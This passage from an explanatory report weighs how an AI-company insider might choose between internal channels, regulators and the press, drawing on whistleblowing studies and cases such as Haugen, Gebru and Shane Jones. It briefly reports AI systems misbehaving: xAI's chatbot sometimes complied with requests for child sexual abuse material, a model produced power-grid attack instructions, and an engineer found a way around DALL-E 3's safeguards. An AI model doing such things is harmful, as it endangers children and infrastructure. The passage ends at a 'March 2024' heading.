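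Ines could safely post that AI companies are moving too fast, but that would not tell anyone about the failed test. If she revealed the test, the company would have a specific claim to answer, but also a much stronger case against her for breaching confidentiality.

### Sixteen anonymous cases

Most insiders who go to the press do not want their names in the story. AIWI selected 30 cases of anonymous reporting from March 2025 to February 2026 and classed 16 of them as AI safety concerns. Seven of those 16 involve OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. The table gives five examples.

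| What insiders reported | Sources | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | One employee and a 200-page internal document | Meta revised the document; 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies; the Senate and the FTC opened inquiries |
| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days | Eight people familiar with the testing | METR supported their account; members of Congress asked questions |
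| xAI's chatbot received requests for child sexual abuse material and sometimes complied | More than 30 current and former workers | Criminal investigations in France and Malaysia; action by British and Australian regulators |
| OpenAI held back research on AI and job losses | Four people and an internal memo | Wide press coverage |
| OpenAI used a custom ChatGPT to trace leaks | One person | A digital rights group called for transparency; legal scholars raised questions about labour law |

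The Meta case is the clearest success. Reuters published the story on 14 August 2025. Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document, and Meta confirmed that it was real. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, the proof was in writing, anyone could see what was wrong, and the company could start to fix it by revising a document. Meta also later overhauled its chatbot policies for teenagers.

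The story about OpenAI's safety testing is closer to Ines's concern. The insiders said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models, not the ones it released. One tester said some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into a test. The story had eight sources, which is a lot, but AIWI doesn't report that OpenAI lengthened its tests afterwards. Longer tests would have delayed its products, which would have cost much more than editing a policy.

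#### What the list can't show

AIWI's list includes only people whose stories were published. If 100 others approached a reporter but their stories were never published, or they lost their jobs first, they would not be on it. So the list can't show how likely an anonymous source is to succeed or to stay anonymous.

It also can't show that a story caused what followed. AIWI notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after The Washington Post published former employees' accounts in February 2026. But police rarely prepare a raid in a few days, and AIWI credits a story from September 2025 with prompting the French investigation. AIWI also lists a 3.2% fall in Meta's share price as a result of a report about a delayed model, but share prices move that much for many reasons.

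Some of the cases are poor examples of anonymous AI whistleblowing. The sources for the story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon included senior officials on the government's side. The people who described OpenAI's subpoenas included named leaders of non-profits. Another case is about slow data centre construction, which has little to do with model safety.

As in Krupski's case, AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. It concludes that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every case. Its summaries don't support a claim that broad, since few of them mention whether anyone tried an internal channel. Former xAI and X employees did say that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers.

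### What going public can cost

#### Legal exposure

Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality promise he had made when he joined. A confidentiality agreement restricts what information someone can share, even if no non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticizing the company. Ines could be free to call her company reckless and still breach her confidentiality agreement by telling a reporter the test result.

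Unlike EU law, which sometimes protects disclosures to the press, California law has no specific protection for them. Her report to the Attorney General would still be protected, but a leak could make a retaliation case harder to win. The company could say it had dismissed her for giving confidential information to a newspaper and would have done so even if she had not contacted an official.

#### Dangerous details

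A reporter who wants proof may ask to see the whole log. Ines should still hold back the model's instructions for attacking a power grid, because they could leak from the newspaper's computers even if the paper never printed them.

#### Distortion

Journalists can misreport even a public statement. Fortune's headline said Coxon was alarmed by what he saw in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic. He had worked there for four months, and the article explained that the three years included his time at OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited his post with bringing Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune together on a bill, although Thune was working on it by July.

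An insider can also lose credibility by sounding extreme. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, so even a sceptic may want to learn more.

Ines can reduce the risk of distortion by giving the reporter one short, accurate claim and saying what she doesn't know. For example, she could say "The log records a failed test, and I haven't found a repeat test" rather than "The company is hiding a disaster". She could also ask to hear her quotes before publication, though many newsrooms would refuse.

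#### Colleagues' trust

If the log appeared in a newspaper, Ines's colleagues would come under suspicion too. The company might restrict access, so that an engineer like Ines would never see the next failed test. Colleagues might also stop writing down bad results, which would make the safety team's work harder.

How colleagues react depends largely on what the insider reveals. After Coxon's posts, several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. He had described a fear that many of them shared, and he had not exposed their work. The safety engineer who wrote the log entry might be less supportive if it appeared in print, especially if she was already trying to get the launch delayed.

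### Why companies want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information private. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it before the company has a fix could help attackers. Details of how a company stores its model weights could help a foreign government steal them. Competitors could copy training methods that were expensive to develop. An investigation may also involve the private information of staff or customers.

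Secrecy can improve safety work. Engineers may report mistakes more readily if they know that the press won't publish their unfinished analysis. A company that has spent three weeks repairing a flaw could also look careless if a newspaper published only the results of the first test.

None of this justified OpenAI's exit agreements. A lifelong ban on criticism does not protect a model from theft, and forbidding people to mention the ban mainly protected OpenAI from embarrassment. Companies can keep technical secrets and still allow safety warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, which AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

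Ines's company could reasonably refuse to publish the log or describe how the model would attack a power grid. It would have much more trouble citing security as a reason not to say whether anyone had repeated the test, because a yes or no would help an attacker little.

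## Effects and personal costs across recorded cases

Before Ines calls the reporter, she might look at what happened to other people who raised concerns internally, with a regulator or with the press. Researchers have collected hundreds of cases, mostly from outside the technology industry. They can describe how particular groups of whistleblowers fared, but they can rarely tell how those people would have fared had they chosen differently.

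### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Nearly three-quarters are American. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

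Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside. At least 83% made their last report outside. The table shows what happened to the whistleblowers.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |
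| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

The results are ranges because public sources often left a question unanswered. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds every unclear one. Beri and Baker found clear retaliation in 17 of 30 cases (57%). If all three unclear cases also involved retaliation, the total would be 20 (67%).

These ranges don't include sampling error, which is larger. Even if the 30 were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could be between about 39% and 81%.

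The recorded cases are not a fair sample, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because the lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded. A nurse whose hospital quietly fixed a problem would not be on Wikipedia, and leaving out people like her makes reporting look more dangerous than it is. An engineer whose company dismissed him before anyone listened would also be missing, which makes reporting look more effective than it is.

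The career gains are also a poor guide for Ines. Beri and Baker's example is Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric and received $2.5 million from the settlement. She didn't work for the company, so it could not dismiss her. By contrast, the most common industry in the sample was intelligence, where giving documents to a newspaper can lead to prison.

### Where people report first, and where they go next

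Records from a British advice line cover more ordinary cases. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) studied 868 people who had raised a concern and phoned the charity Public Concern at Work in 2009 or 2010. Advisers' notes recorded whom each caller had told, in what order, and often how managers had responded.

| Attempt | People | Reported inside | Reported outside | Dismissed, where the notes record managers' response |
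|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 90% | 9% | 29% of 331 |
| Second | 484 | 72% | 24% | 37% of 213 |
| Third | 142 | 60% | 36% | 44% of 57 |
| Fourth | 22 | 45% | 50% | 44% of 9 |

Trade unions received the remaining reports. About half of the callers had started with their line manager, and another fifth with someone more senior. Ines complained to her manager and then wrote to the Attorney General, so she reported externally a little earlier than most callers did. Phoning the reporter would be very unusual, since only about one caller in 200 went to the media first and even fewer did so on the second attempt.

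In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went outside the organization, compared with 9% here. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite surveys of Australian public servants in which 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% never went further. The famous cases therefore greatly overrepresent people who go outside first.

Many people become whistleblowers without setting out to. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe interviews by Rothschild and Miethe with more than 200 Americans. Many had told a line manager and then a senior manager, each time expecting that person to fix the problem, and considered going outside the organization only after both attempts. They almost never predicted the consequences correctly, and their managers' attempts to discredit or punish them often made them determined to continue.

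### Which recipients get results

Vandekerckhove and Phillips also recorded whether callers thought their report had worked. They counted a result as positive if the wrongdoing had stopped or the caller had high hopes for an investigation. After a first report, the result was positive for 11% of callers who had told a line manager and 20% of those who had told a more senior manager. It was positive for 38% of those who had told internal specialists, such as a compliance team or hotline, 53% of those who had told a regulator and 64% of those who had told another outside body, such as a professional association.

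The last three figures are based on only 21, 19 and 14 people, and they reflect what people hoped for more than what they achieved. Across the first three attempts, the notes record a result for 69 reports to regulators, and the wrongdoing had stopped in only two of these. For reports to other outside bodies, it had stopped in five out of 57. People whose managers fixed the problem straight away had little reason to phone an advice line, so the sample probably makes managers look less effective than they are.

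An earlier American study (Dworkin and Baucus, 1998) covered 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Here too, those who had gone outside the company were more likely to have triggered an investigation or a change. Most of those who had stayed inside had complained directly to managers involved in the wrongdoing, which would be a poor choice in any company. The people who went outside also had stronger evidence, which may explain much of their success. A second failed test might make Ines's own manager take her more seriously too.

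However, Miceli and Near (2002), whose work Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise, found no significant difference in effectiveness between internal and external reports in three field studies of US federal employees and North American auditors. So Ines has some reason to expect more from an independent recipient than from her line manager, but the evidence is limited.

#### Who exposes corporate fraud

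In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

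These figures don't show how likely a report is to succeed with each recipient. Every fraud in the sample came to light, so employees whose reports had no effect are missing. Some of the media's successes may also be partly due to employees, because an insider could have secretly tipped off a journalist.

The researchers credited whoever started the chain of events, who was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. Sherron Watkins, the Enron employee usually known as its whistleblower, added important details when the scandal was already emerging.

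Financial rewards seemed to be a strong incentive for employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers could trace three rewards, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits, so there was no sign that the prospect of a reward had led to a large number of false claims.

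### Whether going outside causes retaliation

The largest review of the subject, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), is a meta-analysis of 26 samples with 18,781 people. They found that features of the situation might predict retaliation best. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, they also found that people who reported externally suffered more retaliation. Dworkin and Baucus found the same among their 33 cases, although companies tended to fire internal reporters faster. Everyone in that study had lost their job, so it can't show whether reporting externally makes dismissal more likely.

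In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation. They reviewed 102 American court decisions on retaliation from 2010 to 2018. In 91% of them the whistleblower had reported only internally, and in 5% only to the government.

But most people report internally, so a high share of the cases does not imply a high rate. At least 71% of the British callers had made no recorded report outside their organisation. Kohn and several of his co-authors also work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and they were arguing for a bill to protect internal reporters.

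External reporting and retaliation may be linked because retaliation leads people to report externally. Suppose 100 employees report a problem internally and their companies dismiss 20 of them. Ten of those 20 then go to a regulator, as do five of the 80 who kept their jobs. A researcher who surveyed all 100 afterwards would find that 67% of the external reporters had lost their jobs, compared with 12% of the rest, even though all the dismissals happened before anyone went to the regulator.

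The British records suggest that something like this happens, because dismissal became more common with each of the first three attempts, while most reports were still internal. The recorded rates overstate how common it was, because the notes record managers' response for only 38% of first attempts. Even if companies dismissed none of the other callers, the rates would still rise over the first three attempts, from 11% to 16% to 18%. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also found no convincing difference between how managers responded after reports to regulators and after reports to anyone else.

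Smith (2014), who researched Australian public servants, thought two explanations for retaliation against external whistleblowers were both partly true. People who report externally first may provoke retaliation by skipping the proper channels, while those who do so later have often already fallen out with their employer, so the retaliation was under way before they reported externally.

In their study of American fraud cases, Dyck and colleagues could name 17 of the 27 employee whistleblowers. Of these, 14 said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Five had sued for wrongful dismissal, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had fired them for complaining internally or they had exposed the fraud in revenge for losing their jobs.

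More recent research doesn't settle the question. Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals* cites a 2023 study by the Ethics and Compliance Initiative in which almost half of employees worldwide who had reported misconduct internally experienced retaliation. That rate is high for the supposedly safer route, but without a matching figure for external reporters, it doesn't show which route is worse. In British research described in Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, most participating whistleblowers felt their employer had victimised them.

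Some of the extra retaliation against external reporters therefore almost certainly began before they reported externally. Nobody seems to have measured the rest. To do so, researchers would have to record the date of every report and reprisal, and compare people who had equally strong evidence and equally bad relations with their managers.

Ines's company has not retaliated against her so far, so figures for people who were already in open conflict with their employers may overstate her risk. The studies also usually group all outside recipients together, while California law treats her two outside options, a regulator and the press, very differently.

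The damage can also last beyond the job. *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice*, from the British charity Protect, reports evidence from the charity's advice line that employers effectively blacklist many people who speak up. This could be especially serious for Ines, because few companies build the most advanced models and many of their staff know each other.

### Six cases from technology companies

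Olesen's *Big Tech whistleblowing* (2026) treats technology cases as distinct, partly because digital systems are opaque and intangible. If he is right, figures from hospitals and accounting scandals may not apply well to an AI company.

The closest set of named cases comes from AIWI, which found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology. By March 2026 it had published six with named whistleblowers. Three of the six whistleblowers are Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement; Lukasz Krupski of Tesla; and Shane Jones, who complained about Microsoft's image generator. The other three worked at Facebook and Google.

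#### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen worked on election interference and misinformation as a product manager at Facebook. She says the company ignored her team's recommendations (WBUR, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, 2023). She left in May 2021.

Haugen used almost every outside route at once. AIWI's *Frances Haugen* recounts that she first found a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, who helped her get federal protection and plan the release. That autumn she gave tens of thousands of pages to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. She had wanted to stay anonymous but gave her name in a television interview on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

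Facebook said that the reporting misrepresented its work. Its spokespeople questioned Frances Haugen's credibility, and one described the documents as stolen, but the company never sued her. Her case is weak evidence about retaliation at work because she had already resigned and couldn't be dismissed.

Facebook paused a planned version of Instagram for younger users after the newspaper's reports but before Haugen testified. In 2022 she said the company had made few meaningful changes. According to AIWI, Congress had not passed either of two bills she supported.

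She may have changed some details of the EU's Digital Services Act and made it easier to pass, but the European Commission had already proposed it in December 2020, months before she left Facebook. AIWI says that her testimony directly shaped the law, though its own case study describes lawmakers as "putting the final touches" on new rules when she advised them.

#### Jack Poulson

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist at Google, resigned in 2018 over Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China (AIWI, *Jack Poulson*). He wrote in The Intercept (2018) that he and most of Google's staff learned about the project only when the press revealed it. He spent a month asking for clarification inside the company before he resigned and wrote to US senators.

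AIWI says that his public advocacy contributed to the end of the project. That is plausible, but many others also put pressure on Google. A list circulating at the company named seven employees who said they had quit over a lack of transparency, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company’s secretive China search project*. Fourteen human rights organisations had also signed a joint letter about the project.

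The first press report had already prompted Google's privacy reviewers to look again at the project. They had approved parts of the code after hearing that it did not involve user data, but now found that the system could link people's searches to their phone numbers, sources told The Intercept. The reviewers felt that their colleagues had deliberately misled them. A newspaper report about Ines's failed test might similarly prompt the safety team to ask questions that it thought somebody had already answered.

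#### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues in 2020 about the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Insurance Journal's *AI Ethics Scholar’s Exit Adds to Google’s Employment Practices Woes* (2020) reports that managers wanted the names of Google employees removed from the paper. Gebru objected, and she criticised the process in an email to an internal diversity group. She said Google fired her for the email.

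Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said reviewers had found the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", according to Fortune (2020). He said the paper ignored research showing that developers had at least partly reduced some of the problems it raised.

More than 7,000 people signed an open letter about her dismissal, and members of Congress questioned Google. AIWI reports that after a three-month investigation, Google announced changes to its diversity policies and to how it reviews sensitive research and handles employees' departures. These changes addressed the company's treatment of researchers more than the risks described in the paper, and Google continued building large language models. The paper came out and became a standard reference in AI ethics, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers than Google's approval would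 have.

### Did every case lead to change?

AIWI reports that some form of company-level change followed in all six named cases, but it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact on the company. It also found its cases through public sources. A named whistleblower who appears in the news has almost by definition brought some scrutiny to the company, so hardly any case AIWI could find would have counted as a failure. This makes the result less encouraging for someone in Ines's position than it sounds.

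A stricter test is whether the company changed what the whistleblower had complained about, and whether it would have done so anyway. Google dropped Dragonfly, OpenAI abandoned most of its non-disparagement terms, and Microsoft updated some safety features in Jones's case. Tesla recalled its cars, but the investigation behind the recall had begun without Krupski. Haugen saw few meaningful changes, and Google's new policies did not address Gebru's main warning. On this test, perhaps three of the six were clear successes, and in those the whistleblower was not the only source of pressure.

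The number of cases is also very small. Even if AIWI had picked the six cases at random, six out of six leading to change would be compatible with a true rate far below 100%. If each case had a 61% chance of leading to change, all six would do so about 5% of the time. AIWI narrowed its list of more than 70 cases by topic and has not published outcomes for the others.

AIWI's claim that all six tried internal channels first is also doubtful, since AIWI itself lists Haugen and Kokotajlo as using only external channels. Haugen's team had made recommendations inside Facebook, so whether she tried internal channels first depends on whether ordinary work advice counts as internal reporting. The same question applies to Ines's first message to the launch owner.

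The personal outcomes were mixed. Three of the six founded organisations that work to hold AI companies accountable, Jones kept his job, and Krupski won in court but could not find work. Founding a non-profit may satisfy someone who wants to campaign, but it is less attractive to an engineer like Ines who would rather keep building models safely.

### Comparing the routes

The table brings together the evidence for each route. A blank cell means that there is no usable figure or case.

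| Route | Speed | Effect | Retaliation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager or senior management | | 11–20% of British callers had a positive result after a first report | Almost half of internal reporters in a 2023 global study | Fairly good on how often people start here, weak on effect |
| Compliance team or hotline | | 38% of British callers had a positive result after a first report | | Weak, with only 21 people |
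| Regulator | 28 months from the start of the investigation to Tesla's recall | 53% of British callers had a positive result after a first report, mostly hope of an investigation | No convincing difference from other recipients among British callers | Weak, with only 19 people |
| Legislature | | Haugen's testimony brought wide attention, but Congress did not pass the two bills she backed | | Very weak, with one prominent case |
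| Press or public | Six days for OpenAI to reverse its exit agreements | The media exposed 13% of 216 US corporate frauds, and 24% when larger cases count for more | | Weak, because failed attempts are missing |

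## Choosing the first route and when to change it

Ines has to decide which routes to use and in what order. Some writers think an insider should exhaust the internal channels, then try the authorities, and go to the press only if both fail. Others think the insider can start with whichever route suits the circumstances.

### The debate over order

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote the best-known defence of raising concerns internally first. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes his rule of thumb that engineers may go public about an unsafe product if it will do serious harm and they have told their superiors and then exhausted the company's channels, up to the board of directors. Under this rule, they have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

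With seven days left, Ines has told her manager but not the board, so this rule would not yet permit her to call the reporter. It wouldn't oblige her to either, because an impartial observer might want to see a second test and she has no strong evidence that a newspaper story would stop the launch.

The argument for this order is partly ethical. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that people often think whistleblowing needs a justification, which implies that it is wrong without one. Ines promised to keep the company's information confidential, and she has little reason to break that promise if she can stop the danger without doing so. The safety team also deserves a chance to explain the log before the public judges it.

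There is also a practical argument for reporting internally first. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, expect companies to correct more problems early if they can do so without the cost and embarrassment of public disclosure. Santa Clara University's *Encouraging internal whistleblowing and more* describes Lilanthi Ravishankar's similar argument that much of the damage to a business has already happened by the time an employee goes outside. But that is mainly a reason for companies to build good channels, and it matters less to Ines, who is more worried about the power grid than about her employer's reputation.

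The main weakness of De George's rule is that it has no time limit. If Ines waited for the safety committee to meet, the model would already be on sale by the time she had exhausted the channel.

Other versions of the rule are looser. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* requires the employee to approach the board only if this is necessary and possible. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Orly Lobel also gives priority to internal reports, but thinks it becomes reasonable to report externally once the internal process stops responding. EBSCO's research guide reports general agreement that employees should report internally first, except when there is immediate danger or the employer might remove the evidence.

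An employee who follows the rule can also lose legal protection. *Preparing Fermilab to Carry Out the P5 Plan* (2024), a paper about the American physics laboratory, summarises the lawyer Stephen Kohn's warning that companies regularly argue in court that the law does not protect internal reports. Ronald Goldstein, a whistleblower, complained internally about safety and quality, as De George recommends, at least as a first step. The US Secretary of Labor dismissed his case because the statute did not cover those complaints.

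The philosopher Michael Davis objects to the theory behind the rule. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts his focus on guilt with the view that preventing harm justifies whistleblowing. Davis argues that people whose work contributes to a serious wrong should reveal it to avoid being complicit, even if the harm happens anyway. He thought De George's conditions fitted real cases badly because whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, and some speak only after it has happened, as engineers did after the Challenger space shuttle exploded. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the conditions and the cases.

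Ines prepares models for release, so she would share more of the guilt for a dangerous launch than a colleague who works in the canteen. But she can't work out from Davis's argument where to report. She could end her part in the wrong by writing to the Attorney General and refusing to work on the launch, without calling a newspaper.

The European Commission's 2018 proposal for a whistleblowing directive generally required people to report internally first. Trade unions and campaign groups campaigned against this, and the final directive lets people go straight to an authority. In *Is it freedom?*, Vandekerckhove interprets the campaign through a dispute between the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Quentin Skinner over what it means to be free from interference. In Skinner's view, people who depend on someone else's goodwill are not free, even if that person leaves them alone. By that standard,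 an employee who must first report to the company she is accusing is not free, however well the company behaves.

Under the 2024 Right to Warn letter, whether staff should use official channels before going public depends on how good those channels are. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* quotes the principle that once staff have an adequate anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, they should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go public, but without releasing confidential information unnecessarily. SB 53 has since created part of such a process for covered employees, but it includes no independent organisation. So by the letter's standard, AI companies can't yet insist that staff report internally first.

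In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that going anonymously to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns. The same employee would have preferred more direct and structured channels if they existed.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Most people who favour a fixed order allow exceptions for emergencies and cover-ups, and most people given a free choice would still start with the colleagues who can fix the problem. Starting internally therefore seems a sensible default, as long as the insider checks whether the case is an exception and sets a date for trying another route.

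### Questions that decide the first route

Five questions help to identify the exceptions. The last column gives Ines's answers on the day she read the log.

| Question | Start inside if | Start outside if | Ines on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon could harm come? | There is time to try another route afterwards | An internal attempt would use up all the time | Thirty days |
| Do the people responsible control the channel? | Someone independent of them can act | They would review the complaint themselves | The launch owner does not control the safety team |
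| Could the evidence vanish? | Several teams hold it | One person could delete or rewrite it | Fifteen people can open the log |
| Does an authority have power? | No law covers the danger | A law covers it and officials can act in time | Unclear until a lawyer reads the framework |
| Are the facts safe to publish? | Outsiders could misuse them | Readers can understand the danger without the risky details | The test result is safe, but the instructions are not |

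The answers can favor different routes. Imminent harm is usually a reason to skip slow channels, but the person who can stop it fastest may work for the company. If one of the company's AI agents were breaking into an electric utility's network tonight, Ines should phone the company's security team, who could switch the agent off within minutes. She should then make sure that somebody warns the utility.

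If the evidence might disappear, an authority is usually a better choice than the press, because officials can order a company to keep its records. An authority is also better if the facts are unsafe to publish. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company's method of testing a model could be a trade secret even if the finding that the model is dangerous is not. An insider may therefore be able to report the danger without revealing a trade secret.

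On the first day, most of Ines's answers favoured escalating internally first. By the second Friday, two had changed. Her lawyer had found a probable breach of SB 53, which made the Attorney General a suitable recipient, and she had only a week left.

### Which order is more likely to work

Ines can compare the two orders with a short calculation. Let p be the chance that an internal report fixes the problem, s the chance that going public at once fixes it, and s′ the chance that going public fixes it after an internal report has failed.

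If she starts inside, she succeeds with probability p at the first attempt. In the remaining 1−p of cases she goes public, and succeeds in s′ of those. Her total chance is p + (1−p)s′, and starting inside is more likely to work if this is greater than s. Rearranging gives:

p > (s−s′)/(1−s′)

Suppose that going public at once has a 50% chance of success and that waiting reduces it to 40%. All the numbers in this example are assumed. The threshold is 0.1/0.6, so starting inside is more likely to work if the internal report has more than a one in six chance of success. This can be true even if Ines thinks the report will probably fail, because she can still go public afterwards.

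If the internal report uses up all the time before the launch, s′ falls to zero and the threshold rises to one half. So the less time she has left, the more confident she has to be in the internal channel. If the delay does no harm, s′ equals s, and even a tiny chance of an internal fix makes reporting internally worth trying.

Sometimes s′ is higher than s. For example, a reporter may find "they knew for three weeks and did nothing" a much better story than "an engineer is worried". When s′ is higher, starting with internal escalation is more likely to work, whatever the value of p.

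But s′ can also be lower than it looks, because it applies only to companies that have already ignored an internal report. A company that ignores its own engineers may be unusually stubborn, or its executives may have decided to launch whatever anyone says. If Ines estimates s′ by taking the usual success rate of newspaper stories and subtracting a little for the delay, her estimate may be too high.

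The calculation also treats the routes as alternatives, but some can run at the same time. Suppose a second internal request has a 30% chance of success and a report to the Attorney General has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Ines lost no time by trying both, so she was right to keep asking for a second test after her lawyer contacted the Attorney General's office.

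### False alarms and personal cost

The formula assumes that the danger is real. Earlier, when Ines updated her estimate with Bayes' rule, she put the chance that her company was ignoring a serious danger at 55%. The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary cases like hers, of which 550 are real dangers and 450 are false alarms. It assumes that an internal report has a 30% chance of fixing a real danger and an 80% chance of exposing a false alarm before anyone calls a newspaper.

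| Plan | Real dangers fixed, out of 550 | False alarms that reach the press, out of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Go public at once | 275 | 450 |
| Start inside, then go public if that fails | 319 | 90 |
| Report inside only, because no time remains for another route | 165 | 0 |

If there is time for both routes, starting inside is better on both counts. If there is time for only one, going public fixes 110 more real dangers but takes 450 false alarms to the press. That makes sense only if Ines thinks fixing one real danger is worth about four false alarms, which is easy to believe about an attack on a power grid but much harder to believe about a chatbot that is sometimes rude. A careful reporter would catch some of the false alarms before publication, so going public should do less harm than the table suggests.

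The formula also leaves out how each route could harm Ines. If an internal report works, she doesn't have to go to the press, where she would have the least legal protection. If she suffers retaliation on any route, she can't count on a quick remedy. According to Wilson and colleagues, US officials took nearly four years to complete an investigation triggered by John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. She is entitled to weigh these risks. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether whistleblowing can be a duty when whistleblowers so often lose their jobs and sometimes go to prison.

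Finally, the formula would count a story that stopped the launch as a success even if the newspaper had printed the model's instructions.

### Setting a date and a test

Ines can set her deadlines by working backwards from the launch. Suppose a reporter needs five days to check her story and the company needs two days to react. She then has to call the reporter at least seven days before the launch. If the Attorney General's office needs two weeks before that, she should write to it with 21 days left, which leaves nine of her thirty days for internal reporting. She actually turned to the Attorney General with 18 days left, so the office had only 11 days before she would need to call the reporter.

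These timings are guesses, but even with a rough plan, she would have known on the first day that she couldn't spend three weeks waiting for her manager. If a product is already on sale, there may be no natural deadline, so the insider has to choose one. The three months that EU law gives authorities for feedback would be reasonable for a non-urgent concern but far too long if people were already getting hurt.

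Ines should write down a test along with the date, in advance, like her other conditions for acting. A good test is whether, by Friday, anyone has shown her a second result or told her who will decide before the launch. A colleague who knew nothing about her feelings could apply that test, whereas "I'll go further if I'm not satisfied by Friday" makes the decision depend on her mood that day.

An adequate answer addresses the claim she actually made and includes something that she or an independent person can check. It comes from someone with the authority to decide, early enough for her to act if the answer is wrong. If someone promises her a result by a certain day, she should extend her deadline to the day after.

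She should change routes early if someone starts deleting the evidence or if she learns of an immediate danger to people. The next route can still be internal. If her manager has a conflict of interest, for example, she could go to the safety team or the board.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried almost every route within about three months. He was worried about OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, and Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which was built on it. Both were already available to the public.

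#### December 2023

On 1 December, Jones told his managers he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They told him to use Microsoft's security reporting system as well. GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt* quotes the reply he received that day. It said the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested OpenAI's website, and ended "I am proceeding with case closure." Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing back.

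On 14 December, Jones posted a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and told his managers about it. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached, he says his manager told him that the legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would soon explain why. He deleted it. Over the next month he repeatedly asked for the explanation but never received it, and DALL-E 3 was not suspended.

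#### January and February 2024

On 30 January, days after fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online, Jones wrote to two senators, a member of the House and Washington State's attorney general. This time Microsoft replied publicly that it had investigated his report and found that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image generators. OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. Microsoft added that it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he escalated them publicly. Jones answered that he had used them, and showed the message closing his case.

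In February Jones met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee while continuing to raise his concerns inside Microsoft. On 14 February he wrote an internal post, which received more than 70,000 views, proposing that the company temporarily withdraw Copilot Designer. When Microsoft would not withdraw the product, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". According to Jones, Microsoft did neither.

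#### March 2024

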